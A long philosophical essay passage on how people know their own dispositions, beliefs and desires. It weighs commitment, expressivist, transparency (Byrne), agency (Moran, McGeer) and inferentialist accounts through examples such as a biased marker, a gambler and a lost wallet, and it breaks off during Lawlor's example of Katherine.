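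Baldwin has a simpler explanation of authority. He points out that constitution goes only one way, so if a second-order belief makes a first-order state what it is, the state can't also make the belief what it is, at least not in the same sense. One of Bilgrami's two theses must therefore be the basic one, and Baldwin thinks it is authority. He compares sincere avowals to J. L. Austin's performatives, utterances that do what they describe, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. By saying "I believe that it's raining", a speaker commits herself to its raining and so comes to have the belief she ascribes to herself.

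Baldwin's reading would neatly explain why authority stops at commitments, since people can commit themselves by speaking but can't give themselves a calm temper that way. But the comparison with promising isn't exact. A man who promises to return a book has promised even if he intends to keep the book, whereas a man who says he believes in God just to please his grandmother has not acquired the belief. Because sincerity matters in the second case, Baldwin's reading still needs an account of what sincerity requires.

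Bilgrami rejects this reading. He says avowals appear in only one of his arguments for authority, and only because they express second-order beliefs. He borrowed the word "constitutive" from Wright and used it only to contrast self-knowledge with perception, in which the thing perceived is independent of the perceiving. In self-knowledge, the state and the belief about it depend on each other, and neither is primary.

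Bilgrami also resists a comparison with colour. On some views, people's judgements about colour help determine what colours things have. Such views tend to lead to anti-realism, on which there are no colour facts independent of what people judge. Bilgrami wants to avoid anti-realism about the mind, and he suggests that other people can perceive one's beliefs and desires.

He seems right to reject Baldwin's reading. If avowing a belief created it, the anxious woman would have had no commitment about her health until somebody asked how she was. Coliva takes a middle position. She thinks that people can form a commitment just by going over their reasons, without ascribing anything to themselves, but that they sometimes form one through self-ascription.

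### Expressing a state

According to expressivists, people have authority about their own mental states because they express those states when they talk about them. Bar-On defends this kind of view in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), as does David Finkelstein in *Expression and the Inner* (2003). On this view, a man who says "I'm furious with you" expresses his fury much as he would by slamming a door, though his sentence, unlike the slam, is true or false. He needs no evidence to say it, just as he would need none to slam the door. Coliva accepts part of this view in *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*. She thinks that people first express a belief by asserting that P, and then learn to say "I believe that P" instead.

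Expressivism gives a better account of urges than Bilgrami does. When a smoker says he is dying for a cigarette, his statement seems about as authoritative as anyone's could be. On Bilgrami's view he has no authority, because an urge is a disposition. An expressivist can say that the smoker is expressing the urge.

This doesn't work for most other dispositions. A woman who remarks that she is a jealous person is usually summing up her record, not expressing jealousy. Finkelstein uses a similar contrast to explain what makes a state conscious. On this account, a state is conscious if the person can express it merely by ascribing it to herself. Jane, who inferred from the way she searched her husband's pockets that she believed he was unfaithful, can report this belief but can't express it just by saying that she has it. Her report has no more authority than a friend's would have on the same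 evidence.

Even when someone says he has an urge, he may not have it. The smoker may say out of habit that he is dying for a cigarette, then find that he doesn't want one when someone offers it. We can say that he wasn't really expressing an urge, but this is much like saying that Victor never really had a second-order belief.

### Taking people's word for it

Another view, which Wright discussed and some philosophers attribute to Wittgenstein, is that authority is fundamentally the custom of taking people's word about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says "I believe that it's raining" and gets the reply "No, you don't." Ordinarily, the person who replies this way has misunderstood how we talk about one another's minds.

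People have no such custom for most dispositions. When a man says he is very patient, his wife can say "No, you're not" without misunderstanding anything, and she may well know better than he does. Employers ask for references because they don't simply take an applicant's word that she is reliable. People do usually defer to one another about urges, so the custom doesn't match Bilgrami's distinction exactly.

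The existence of a custom doesn't explain why people defer about beliefs and not about patience. Bilgrami's account of commitment suggests an explanation, even if his sincerity argument has a gap. When Juliet says that she believes in racial equality, she is telling people what they may hold her to, and it would be strange not to let her make that commitment. The man at dinner is only predicting how he will behave, and anyone who has seen him wait in a queue can make a different prediction.

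## Whether looking outward reveals one's dispositions

People who want to know what they believe about something usually think about the thing itself instead of examining themselves. This is called the transparency method. Gareth Evans's example is the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" He said that to answer it, he would have to attend to the same things as if someone had asked him whether there will be a third world war. Presumably he would think about armies and alliances, and if he concluded that war was coming, he would say that he thinks so.

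Looking outward to learn about one's own state of mind is natural, but it is odd that it works. Neta, in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, asks how someone can learn anything about her state of mind from evidence about a war, when the war has nothing to do with it. He points out that the puzzle remains even if the question is really about a disposition, namely whether her evidence disposes her to believe that there will be a war, because it is just as hard to see how she could learn about her dispositions from geopolitics. Perhaps she learns of them from the way she responds to the evidence in thought, but then we need to know how she knows her responses.

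### Byrne's schema

Alex Byrne's solution is that she makes an inference. Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, takes its form from the philosopher André Gallois:

> p
>
> So, I believe that p.

By ordinary standards this is a terrible inference. It may be raining in Lima, but that is no evidence that a man in Leeds believes it is. Byrne admits that the premise neither entails the conclusion nor makes it likely. Yet anyone who reasons in this way reaches a true conclusion:

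1. Someone infers "I believe that p" from the premise that p.
2. Nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing the premise.
3. So she believes that p, which is what she concluded.

Inferring "I believe that p" from p can give a true conclusion even when p is false. In an example Byrne takes from Gallois, a man believes his fortune-teller's false prediction that he will meet a beautiful stranger. If he reasons "I'm going to meet a beautiful stranger, so I believe that I am", he is right about what he believes, though he would be wrong to conclude that he *knows* he will meet her. Byrne's one reservation is that someone might lose the belief between premise and conclusion, but he thinks we can ignore this.

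Byrne says that such conclusions could not easily have been false, and that the schema describes how people in fact find out what they believe. He doesn't claim to have proved that the conclusions are knowledge, but he thinks we should assume they are unless there is a compelling reason to deny it.

The schema works only for one's own mind, because step 2 concerns the person who makes the inference. If a woman reasons "There will be a war, so my brother believes there will be a war", her reasoning guarantees that she believes there will be a war, but not that her brother does. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, notes that she could use the method to learn what an omniscient being believes, but only when her own judgements were true. When she applies it to herself, she reaches the right answer about what she believes even if she is wrong about the war.

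### Accounts without the inference

Jordi Fernández thinks that no inference is necessary. On his "bypass model", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person bases a belief and the belief that she has it on the same thing. For example, a woman who sees snow falling believes that it is snowing, and the sight of the snow also leads her directly to believe that she has this belief. She is likely to be right, because people who see snow falling tend to believe that it is snowing. This connection is weaker than Byrne's, since a woman who knew a film crew was working outside might see what looked like snow and not believe that it was snowing.

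Christopher Peacocke thinks that when someone judges that it is snowing, the judgement is her reason for ascribing the belief to herself. On his view, she needn't notice that she is making the judgement, just as an itch gives her a reason to scratch without any further awareness of the itch. He thinks the step from judgement to belief is rational because making a judgement is the basic way of forming a belief.

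Peacocke's view comes closest to explaining how looking outward could reveal a disposition. On his view, a judgement is an event, but making one gives a person a reason to ascribe a set of tendencies to herself. That reason is only as good as the connection between judging and those tendencies. If Peacocke is right, Juliet's judgement, in Schwitzgebel's example, that the races are equally intelligent gives her a reason to think she has the dispositions that usually go with that belief, but the reason is misleading.

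Coliva objects that a person can't always tell whether she is making a judgement. The thought "things will look up" might be a judgement or a wish, and it may feel the same either way. Conor McHugh replies that judging has a feel of its own, at least in cases of ordinary self-knowledge. Even so, Juliet couldn't tell from the feel of judging how she will mark an essay.

### Whether the step makes sense from inside

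Matthew Boyle calls Byrne's inference "mad". If someone asks a woman why she thinks she believes that there will be a war, "because there will be a war" is a hopeless answer. Mark, on the Blog of the APA, turns this into a dilemma. If her premise is that she has accepted that there will be a war, she already knows her own mind and the account is circular, but if it is only that there will be a war, the inference is mad. In *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, Barnett (2014) grants that the inference reliably gives true conclusions but denies that it can justify them.

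Fernández thinks his model avoids the objection because the woman at the window has access to the basis of her belief about herself, and that belief will seem reasonable to her. Roche defends the method by pointing out that people may use it without realizing it, which would explain why a belief about one's own belief often seems to have no basis. He considers it largely irrelevant whether the step counts as an inference. It may be more like moving from any premise to "Either it's Tuesday or it isn't", which can't go wrong even though the premise is no evidence for the conclusion.

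Markos Valaris has a different reason for denying that it is an inference. People can use ordinary inferences to work out what follows from something they merely suppose. For example, "Suppose the bridge is closed. Then the bus will be late" is good reasoning. "Suppose the bridge is closed. Then I believe that the bridge is closed" is not, because the bridge could be closed without the speaker believing it. Byrne's guarantee depends on the speaker believing the premise, and someone who only supposes it needn't believe it. Byrne could accept this and say that the inference is an unusual one. But the limitation is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn about dispositions in this way, since many dispositions concern situations that a person can only suppose.

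Some philosophers conclude that there is no step from judging something to be true to knowing that one believes it. On Boyle's view, believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of a single state, and looking outward only makes explicit what the believer already tacitly knew. Antonia Peacocke, in *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, argues that one mental act can be both a judgement that there will be a war and a self-ascription of that belief. She finds Boyle's view hard to accept because it implies that people who have a belief they can't access also have knowledge of it that they can't access. People do seem to be surprised to discover that they have believed something for years.

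### Finding a belief or making one

Nishi Shah and David Velleman raise a problem that is more serious for dispositions. A woman asked whether she believes there will be a third world war may think about it for the first time and conclude that there will. She then knows what she believes now, but she has not found out what she believed when she heard the question. Telling her not to draw new conclusions won't help, because to obey she would have to know which conclusions she had already drawn.

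Byrne replies that the method doesn't require a new investigation. If someone asks him whether he believes that Obama was born in Hawaii, he recalls that Obama was born there and concludes that he believes it, without going over the evidence. Transparency theorists can also say that knowing a belief one has just formed is still self-knowledge.

Byrne's reply seems right for facts that a person has already stored in memory, but people may not be able to tell whether they are recalling a fact or only now concluding it. A man who says he thinks the chemist is open on Sundays may have remembered this or worked it out on the spot. Gertler denies that looking outward reveals dispositional beliefs, but allows that it may give knowledge of what someone is currently judging.

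The problem matters most for dispositions because people usually want to know about dispositions they had before they asked. Owen has never considered whether his neighbour is honest. When his daughter asks, he remembers that the neighbour returned his ladder and found his cat, and judges that he is honest. By following Byrne's schema, Owen then forms a true belief about what he thinks. But for six years he has locked his shed whenever the neighbour is in the garden, and he may well do so again this evening. He learns nothing about this tendency from his new judgement. Reflecting on the question might also weaken the tendency he was trying to discover, since Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft found that thinking about one's reasons can change what one already thought.

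Declan Smithies defines belief in a way that seems to solve the problem. His argument, as Gertler (2021) presents it in *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality*, starts from the claim that beliefs like those in Moore's paradox are always irrational. Smithies thinks the best explanation is that rational people know all their beliefs. Otherwise, someone who believed that it was raining might have misleading evidence that she didn't believe it, and she could then reasonably believe "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

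To explain how anyone could know all her beliefs, Smithies says that believing something means being disposed to judge it true when one consciously considers the question. On this definition, if Owen judges that his neighbour is honest as soon as he considers it, he was already disposed to do so and therefore already believed it, so his daughter's question revealed the belief without creating it.

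This works only if the question leaves the disposition as it was. A device like the one in C. B. Martin's example could make a dead wire live when a conductor came near, and a question can similarly create the disposition it is meant to reveal. Perhaps Owen had no tendency to judge his neighbour honest until his daughter got him thinking about the ladder. Smithies would have to distinguish between judgements people make directly on considering the question and those they reach by working out an answer, and Owen may not know which kind he made.

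Smithies also makes beliefs easier to know by defining them narrowly. By his definition, a habit of locking the shed is not part of what Owen believes. Owen could therefore know all his beliefs about his neighbour without realizing that he treats the neighbour like a thief. Gertler argues in her 2011 chapter that even a highly rationalistic conception of belief would not rescue the transparency method.

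### Desires

Byrne thinks the method applies to every kind of mental state. If people learned about their beliefs in one way and their desires in another, he argues, we should expect to find somebody who had lost one ability and kept the other, but there don't seem to be any such people. For desires, he suggests that the outward question is whether something is desirable. When he wonders whether to stay at home and crochet or go to a concert, he thinks about the merits of each. If he judges that the concert is desirable, he concludes that he wants to go.

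This conclusion can be false, because people can judge that something is desirable without wanting it. In an example of Byrne's that Roche quotes, Byrne is lying on the sofa feeling miserable. He knows that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go. Byrne says the method has an exception. He doesn't conclude that he wants to go, because he knows that he intends to stay on the sofa and judges that staying there isn't desirable.

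Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, objects that a person may see plenty of good in staying on the sofa, which is comfortable and takes no effort, and still know that she doesn't want to exercise. Similarly, Ashwell thinks it would be valuable to have children in a loving home, but she has no desire to, and she thinks the childless life she intends to lead is also good. Byrne's exception covers neither case. When there is nothing good about staying on the sofa, the only reason to stay there is that one doesn't want to exercise. So the person has to know what she wants before she can form the intention that Byrne uses to explain how she knows it.

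Ashwell suggests that people should attend to how valuable things *appear*. A person may believe her dentist that flossing is desirable even if it doesn't appeal to her. Another glass of wine may look attractive even though she judges it a bad idea, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. In *Projection Desire and Transparency*, Ashwell again argues that people's desires show in how they experience the world.

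This is a better way to detect a disposition, since finding wine attractive is part of what someone who wants wine tends to do. But it depends on a causal connection between desires and appearances, and Ashwell admits that transparency theorists would then lose one of the main advantages of their view, that self-knowledge needs no special mechanism. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that the accounts of Moran, Byrne and Ashwell all fail, either because they don't adequately explain people's authority about their desires or because the methods they describe don't really involve looking outward.

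Roche defends Byrne by arguing that judgements and desires don't have to match perfectly, and that they usually do match because they have the same causes. For example, his interest in philosophical questions about personal identity makes him both want to watch the television series *Severance* and judge that it is worth watching. His hardest case is Sinclair, who has decided that he urgently needs to give up smoking but keeps glancing at the handbag where a colleague has her cigarettes. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge for nicotine rather than a desire for a cigarette. If Sinclair nevertheless says that he wants one, he has inferred this from evidence about himself.

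Roche may be right about desires, but his defence concedes that looking outward does not reveal the urge, as Bilgrami's distinction between commitments and dispositions would lead one to expect. Sinclair can find out what he is committed to by thinking about whether a cigarette is desirable, but the urge is a disposition that persists whatever he concludes. Mark similarly thinks the transparency method works for beliefs as commitments because the concept of belief makes it appropriate to believe something only if it is true.

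### Character traits

To use the transparency method on a character trait, a person would have to answer a question about the world in place of the question about herself. No outward question seems to correspond to Quassim Cassam's example, "Am I generous?" Neither "Is generosity a good thing?" nor "Does this appeal for flood victims deserve my money?" will do, because a miser can answer yes to both and still give nothing.

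Byrne's argument that people know all their mental states in the same way does not apply to traits. He said that nobody seems to know her beliefs in the normal way but not her desires. But many people know what they believe and want but have no idea that they are mean.

Some traits do affect how the world looks. An irritable man finds the waiter slow, the music idiotic and the other drivers maddening, so perhaps he could detect his temper in roughly the way Ashwell describes for desires. But looking outward, he learns that the waiter is slow. To conclude that he is irritable, he has to reason from evidence about himself, by noticing how often things annoy him and that they don't annoy his wife.

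Looking outward can also fail to reveal bias. When a black student doesn't look bright to Juliet, she could reason "He isn't very bright, so I believe that he isn't very bright." She could do this with one student after another and be right about her own belief every time, without ever noticing that she is biased.

### Would I return a lost wallet?

Asking what someone would do in a situation she isn't in is the closest human counterpart to asking whether a glass would break. The nearest thing in Byrne's work is his account of intention, on which people find out what they intend by reasoning "I will do it, so I intend to do it." He makes an exception for predictions that rest on evidence. A student who skipped the lectures may know that he is going to fail the exam, and a marathon runner may know that she will wear down her shoes, but neither intends it. A man who has just decided to go to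 a dinner party doesn't need such evidence to think that he will go.

Nora is on a bus and wonders whether she would return a lost wallet. She imagines one on the seat next to her, with eighty pounds and a driving licence inside. She thinks of the owner searching his pockets and of how easy it would be to hand the wallet to the driver, and she concludes that it ought to go back.

Byrne's schema now lets her be sure that she believes the wallet should be returned. She may also be right to think that she wants to return it, if she usually wants what she judges desirable. If she has decided on the spot to return any wallet she finds, she can say that she intends to. But she wanted to know what she was already like when she got on the bus. A decision she has just made doesn't show that, and she may not stick to it.

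To conclude that she would return the wallet, an agent must also assume that she would do what she judges she ought to do. That assumption can be false, since people can judge that they ought to return a wallet and still keep the money. Byrne's schema, which moves from "p" to "I believe that p", needs no such assumption, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it.

Nora's brother Felix might imagine the same wallet, consider the same reasons and reach the same verdict just as sincerely, although he would pocket the cash if nobody was looking. Since their reasoning and verdict are the same, neither can tell from these who would return the wallet. To find out, Nora would have to consider how she has behaved in the past, for example whether she said anything when a shop gave her too much change.

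Looking outward predicts conduct well when people act on their judgements, as they do on many matters. Someone who judges that the milk is off won't put it in her tea. The method probably works badly for habits, tempers and biases, which often operate without any judgement or against it. Its accuracy also depends on what a person includes in the imagined case. Nora didn't imagine that she was late for work, or that her rent was due on Friday.

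Nora could imagine the scene more vividly and notice whether the cash tempts her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Timothy Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn as saying that people can detect unconscious dispositions by picturing a future situation and attending to how it would make them feel. This may well be a better test of Nora's honesty than weighing the reasons for returning the wallet. But, as Ashwell points out, a person who monitors her own reactions is no longer looking only at the world. Nora could rely on her verdict alone if she were entitled to assume that her reasons settle what she does. Richard Moran uses an assumption of this kind to defend the transparency method for belief.

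## Knowing a disposition by deciding what to do

Richard Moran thinks people often know their own attitudes because they have made up their minds. A man who says "I don't know what I want for dinner" might have a craving he can't identify, but more likely he hasn't decided yet. He thinks about curry and pasta and settles on curry. He then knows what he wants because he has decided, not because he has discovered a desire he already had when he spoke.

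Moran distinguishes two questions that people often put in the same words. The theoretical question is what one in fact believes, wants or will do, and one answers it with evidence about oneself. The deliberative question is what to believe, want or do, and one answers it by weighing reasons. The woman in Evans's example thinks about armies when someone asks whether she expects a war. Moran thinks she is making up her mind, answering the deliberative question in place of the theoretical one. Byrne thinks she is making a reliable inference.

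This makes sense only if her belief is up to her. Moran means that what she believes depends on what she takes the reasons to show, not that she can believe whatever she likes. She couldn't come to expect a war just because somebody paid her to. Many desires are up to people in the same way, even if they never deliberated about them. If a man wants a new job because it will be easier on his back, and then learns that it involves more lifting than his present one, he will normally stop wanting it. Hunger is different, because it comes over him whatever he thinks about food, and he has to deal with it much as he would with a broken leg.

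### The right to assume that reasons settle one's attitudes

The woman still needs some justification for answering a question about herself by thinking about armies. Moran's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody could think rationally without the right to assume that her reasons shape her attitudes.
2. People do think rationally, so they have this right.
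3. Anyone with this right may answer "Do I believe that p?" by considering the reasons for and against p.

To see why he accepts step 1, imagine a driver who concludes that the tunnel is the quickest route but treats it as an open question whether he now believes this. He might look for evidence about himself and conclude that he probably does. But he would then have to ask whether he believes that conclusion too. If none of his conclusions settled what he thought, reasoning would be pointless.

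Tyler Burge argues from responsibility instead. Rational agents are obliged to try to keep their beliefs consistent and in line with their evidence. To do this, they must rely on judgements about what they believe, so Burge concludes that they are entitled to those judgements. Suppose Carol has told a friend that the ferry runs every day, but has booked a bus for Sunday because she thinks there is no ferry. She can hardly resolve this conflict without judging that she believes both things. If Burge's argument works, she is entitled to such judgements in general, while Moran's argument supports one particular way of reaching them.

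Neither argument shows that the judgements are true. A night watchman who must report on every door may be entitled to rely on the screen in his office, but his duty to report doesn't make the cameras work. Keeling, also mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Moran by pointing out that people make up reasons for their attitudes. She thinks this shows that they feel obliged to know their reasons. But the shoppers who credited a product's quality were wrong about why they preferred it, so feeling obliged to know their reasons didn't give them that knowledge.

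Both arguments also apply only to attitudes that reasons are supposed to govern. Carol can work out how to get to the island without knowing whether she is irritable before breakfast.

### Alienation

Suppose a woman in psychoanalysis becomes convinced that she feels betrayed by her brother, because her dreams and her silences at family dinners suggest it. Yet when she thinks about her brother himself, she can't find anything he did that was a betrayal. Moran would say she can report her feeling but can't avow it. He uses "avow" only for statements that people make by considering the matter itself (here, what her brother did) rather than evidence about themselves. She is alienated from the feeling, since she knows about it only as she might know about somebody else's.

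Moran imagines someone with complete and faultless access to her own states, whose thinking nevertheless makes no difference to what she feels. More evidence wouldn't help her. Victoria McGeer's *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007) compares her to a telepath observing another person's mind. Being able only to observe is not a defect in a telepath, but something is badly wrong when a person can relate to her own mind only in this way. According to *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*, Moran considers the inability to avow one's own states an ethically damaging defect.

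On a view like Georges Rey's, the woman has two kinds of attitude, one that explains her behaviour and another that she avows. Moran objects that this removes the conflict, because attitudes of different kinds might each be all right in their own way, like a commitment to patience alongside a short temper. He thinks that avowing a belief and inferring it from evidence are two ways of knowing the same state.

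This makes Moran's view riskier than Bilgrami's. Bilgrami can count Juliet's avowal of racial equality as true of her commitment even if her reactions are biased, whereas Moran has to accept that her behaviour is evidence about the belief she avows. But if Moran is right, people can also learn more by making up their minds, because the state they come to know explains their conduct.

### The gambler who knows his record

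Moran borrows Sartre's case of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Suppose he has made the same resolution five times before and broken it within a month each time. On Friday a friend asks whether he will gamble this weekend.

He has decided not to go, so he can answer "No". But he also knows his record, which makes his resolution look like a feeling that has never yet lasted. Sartre describes him as thinking he had put a real barrier between himself and gambling, then finding that he must make the resolution all over again.

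According to Moran, the gambler wants to rely on his resolution as he might rely on a locked door. But the resolution is only as strong as his commitment to his reasons for quitting. If those reasons no longer seem enough, and he looks for evidence that he will keep his resolution anyway, he is no longer fully resolved, which is itself evidence that he will break it. His friend can estimate his chances without affecting them, as long as she keeps her estimate to herself.

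Moran thinks the gambler can evade his responsibility by ignoring his record or by using it as an excuse. He might tell his wife to forget the past because he is a new man. Or he might tell her that whether he will gamble is an empirical question, and that her guess is as good as his. The second answer is strange because he is the one who has to decide whether to gamble, though it sounds more honest than the first.

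Berislav Marušić discusses a similar problem about promises. Someone who promises to do something seems insincere unless he believes he will do it, but his record may suggest that he will probably fail. Marušić thinks the promiser can rationally believe, against this evidence, that he will keep his promise, if keeping it is up to him and he has good enough reasons to keep it. If he relied only on the odds, he would be treating his own action as something that happens to him.

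This may be right about promises, though his wife would still be unwise to rely on his. If he gambles anyway, he never knew that he would stay away, however rational his belief was. He also can't promise not to feel drawn to the tables, because that isn't up to him in the way that gambling on Saturday is. So even if Marušić is right, the gambler has reason to trust his decision about Saturday but no reason to think that he has lost his tendency to gamble.

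### Ascribing an attitude and then living up to it

The gambler might ask the casino to turn him away, or train himself to find the tables dull. Moran is suspicious of such methods. He says that a person who produces an attitude in himself by training, drugs or the help of friends is still passive towards it, because he has inflicted it on himself.

McGeer thinks this is too strict. On her account, people need to know what to expect from one another, and they rely on what others say about themselves. Someone who says "I want to go to the beach" therefore commits herself to acting on it, such as by going when she gets the chance. If she doesn't go, she can explain why, take back what she said or behave differently in future. She can know what she wants without observing herself, because she makes her words true by acting on them.

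Similarly, Kloosterboer (2019), in *Attitude and Commitment*, says that people exercise their agency in sticking to their commitments as well as in making them.

McGeer's account covers dispositions more fully than Moran's because she thinks beliefs and desires are complex dispositions to think, speak, feel and act. A person can judge that something is true without yet having all the tendencies that go with believing it. In McGeer's example, a trainee pilot has judged that she should trust her instruments over her bodily sensations, which can mislead her. She also knows that under stress she may follow her gut instead of behaving like someone who believes this, so she arranges for a warning buzzer or a co-pilot to remind her.

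In a note, McGeer compares her terms with Bilgrami's. Her term "judgement" is close to his "commitment", and her "belief" is closer to his "disposition". So she gives people a kind of authority about states for which Bilgrami gives them none. For Bilgrami, the woman with the pile of unanswered letters only needs to be ready to do better, but for McGeer she must succeed reasonably often, because that is how she makes what she says about herself true.

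The account can also include attitudes that don't respond to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the obligation to live up to what one says is an ordinary practical one and comes from having given others something to rely on. This seems to fit some character traits too. For example, a woman who tells her new colleagues that she is punctual can make it true by setting her watch five minutes fast.

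McGeer defends these methods with two characters from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The vicar, Farebrother, loves Mary Garth but has pleaded with her on behalf of young Fred Vincy. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances with Mary. He doesn't trust himself to resist, so he tells Fred about the temptation, which warns Fred and makes it harder for Farebrother to give in. McGeer thinks it would be unfair to call Farebrother psychologically defective because he needed to do this.

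The banker, Bulstrode, has no such trouble. Once he decides that God's cause requires something, he wants it wholeheartedly. But he doesn't notice that his need to feel important is guiding his reasoning, and he ends up close to murder. His attitudes follow his deliberation better than Farebrother's do, yet he knows much less about his own dispositions. McGeer acknowledges that Moran also thinks people need to look at themselves from both points of view, but she puts more weight than he does on the danger of trusting one's own reasoning.

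It is less clear what Farebrother has made true about himself. Telling Fred made him more likely to support Fred, but he didn't stop wanting Mary. Self-control can mask a disposition, much as a sedative masks a violent temper. A mother who counts to ten whenever her son spills his milk may still be impatient but good at controlling it. She has made her conduct patient, but not yet all of her tendencies. After some years she may no longer need to count, and then "I am patient" will be true.

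The woman at the beach could have a similar problem. She might go every Saturday because she once said she wanted to, and be bored every time. Her friends could then predict what she did, but she would be wrong about what she wanted.

When someone announces an intention, it is natural for her later actions to confirm it. But if Victor, who shrugged at the record of his housework, says on Monday that he does his share and only starts doing it on Tuesday, what he said on Monday is still false.

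### Whether agency explains the knowledge

Lucy O'Brien objects that Moran demands too much reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the woman who thinks about armies is justified in saying she believes there will be a war only if she recognises that her reasons for expecting war are also evidence that she believes it. This requires some grasp of what deliberation is, which ordinary people don't seem to need. A small child can say "I think Granny's coming on Saturday" without knowing that reasons shape beliefs.

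Moran could reply to O'Brien that the child is entitled to rely on an assumption she couldn't state. But then the child doesn't understand what justifies her in saying what she thinks, which was also the complaint against Byrne's inference. Moran would therefore lose some of his advantage over Byrne.

These accounts also face the general worry that knowledge normally depends on the thing known, whereas here the attitude depends on the person's decision. A thermostat helps to show why the accounts could still be right. A thermometer reads twenty degrees because the room is at twenty degrees. A thermostat's setting can be an equally good guide to the temperature, but only because the heating warms the room to whatever temperature someone has chosen. If the boiler breaks down, the setting is no longer a guide to the room's temperature.

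A decision can also be a good guide to what someone thinks or will do, provided it controls what she thinks or does. Moran and Burge try to show that people are entitled to rely on this control when they reason. But the control varies greatly between dispositions, and people learn how much they have partly by seeing whether their decisions take effect. The gambler's five past decisions are evidence that he has little control over his gambling.

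Brie Gertler questions whether rational agency is needed to explain what is special about self-knowledge. An empiricist, who takes self-knowledge to be knowledge of ordinary facts about oneself, can accept everything in the comparison with the thermostat. When a person judges that there will be a war, she reliably comes to believe it, so she is usually right when she says she believes it. Whether she is also responsible for the belief doesn't seem to affect this.

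Moran might answer that the empiricist can't explain alienation. But the trouble with the woman's sense of betrayal seems to lie in the feeling itself, which persists although she can see no reason for it. Suppose she also notices how many flats in Glasgow she has been looking at online, and infers that she wants to move there. If she then thinks it over and finds excellent reasons to move, she isn't alienated from this desire, even though she learned of it by inference.

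Moran can accept this case, because he says only that something is wrong if a person *can't* come to know an attitude by avowing it. But then alienation has more to do with whether her attitudes respond to reasons than with how she finds out about them, and an empiricist can agree that it is bad if they don't respond. Moran explains well why it matters to people to be able to speak for their own attitudes, but it is less obvious that he needs agency to explain how they know what those attitudes are.

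### Making up one's mind and acting otherwise

Timothy Wilson's experiments on analysing reasons raise a problem for the accounts that rely on decision. His work with Dolores Kraft showed that analysing reasons can change an attitude, and Wilson's work also suggests that it can weaken the link between an attitude and behaviour. A person may therefore have made up her mind as Moran describes and still be unreliable about what she was like before or what she will do next.

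In *Elusive reasons*, Lawlor (2003) argues that findings of this sort from social psychology suggest someone can author an attitude and still lack authority when she ascribes it to herself. This is an objection to the view that people have authority about their attitudes because they author them. That view seems to protect authority from evidence that people describe themselves badly, since an author doesn't need to be a good observer.

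Suppose Priya is choosing between two flats. She lists what matters to her, finds that the flat by the station has lower rent and a shorter travelling time, and concludes that she prefers it. She reached this conclusion on her own and could defend it. Yet over the next week she keeps walking past the other flat, plans where her desk would go in it, and eventually signs its lease. If she did form a preference for the flat by the station, it had very little influence on what she did.

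Lawlor concludes that what people say about their attitudes is authoritative partly because it reliably expresses the attitudes that govern their later choices and behaviour. Authorship alone does not satisfy this condition, since Priya's statement fails it even though she arrived at her preference by weighing reasons.

Moran could say that Priya simply changed her mind, or that her case is an exception, since he claims only that people's conclusions generally settle what they think. But Priya couldn't tell from her deliberation that it would be an exception. And if analysing reasons can weaken the link with behaviour, thinking harder about the flats might not have helped.

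The problem is probably worst for preferences that people find hard to explain, such as a liking for a flat or a face. But when Carol works out that there is no ferry on Sunday, she is unlikely to go and wait for one. Wilson himself accepts, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that the conscious self produces them. Carol's reasoning about the ferry produces her decision to take the bus, so Moran's account and those of his critics give the same result in her case.

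### Dispositions that resist decision

Some dispositions come directly from decisions. Nora, on her bus, can decide to return any wallet she finds. If she usually keeps to such decisions, deciding this gives her a tendency to return wallets, and she knows she has it because she knows what she decided.

Habits and traits such as punctuality take longer to change. A decision can start the change, but the person knows that she has changed only when she has some record of success. Urges and phobias are harder to change, since they often persist even when the person firmly judges that there is nothing to want or to fear. Someone terrified of spiders can decide to pick one up, and perhaps manage it, while remaining terrified.

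Biases are even harder to manage, because a person can't manage a tendency she hasn't noticed. Juliet knows about her bias, so she can mark essays without looking at the names. This protects her students but doesn't change her bias. Bulstrode hadn't noticed his need to feel important, so he couldn't take even this sort of precaution against it. McGeer's methods depend on a kind of self-knowledge that they don't supply, since Farebrother had to notice that he was tempted before he could do anything about it.

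The tendency to break one's resolutions is a special case. The gambler can resolve to keep his resolutions, but he has no more reason to rely on this resolution than on the other five. People can learn about themselves by deciding only if their decisions usually last, and they have to look at their past behavior to find out whether they do.

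## Inferring one's dispositions, and how often people get them wrong

When the gambler counts his broken resolutions, he learns about himself by a method his wife could also use. Gilbert Ryle thought people learn most things about themselves this way. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he said that we can find out the same sorts of things about ourselves as about others, and that "the methods of finding them out are much the same". People have more evidence about themselves than about others, because they are always present when they act, but Ryle thought this was only a difference of degree.

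According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle compared noticing one's own silent speech to eavesdropping. Nobody else can hear it, but he thought that listening to it was much like listening to somebody talk.

Inferentialism is the view that people know their own attitudes or dispositions by inference, usually from evidence about themselves. Many philosophers find this absurd as an account of belief. Davidson, for example, objected that he seldom needed evidence to find out what he believed. The view is less absurd as an account of dispositions. A man who wonders whether he is stingy might try to remember when he last bought a round of drinks, and his friends would look to the same evidence.

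### How Katherine finds out what she wants

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, gives a detailed example of this kind of inference. Katherine is beside her son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head, and she can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or something else. She then notices that when she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and that she feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child, and waits to see whether she resists the idea.

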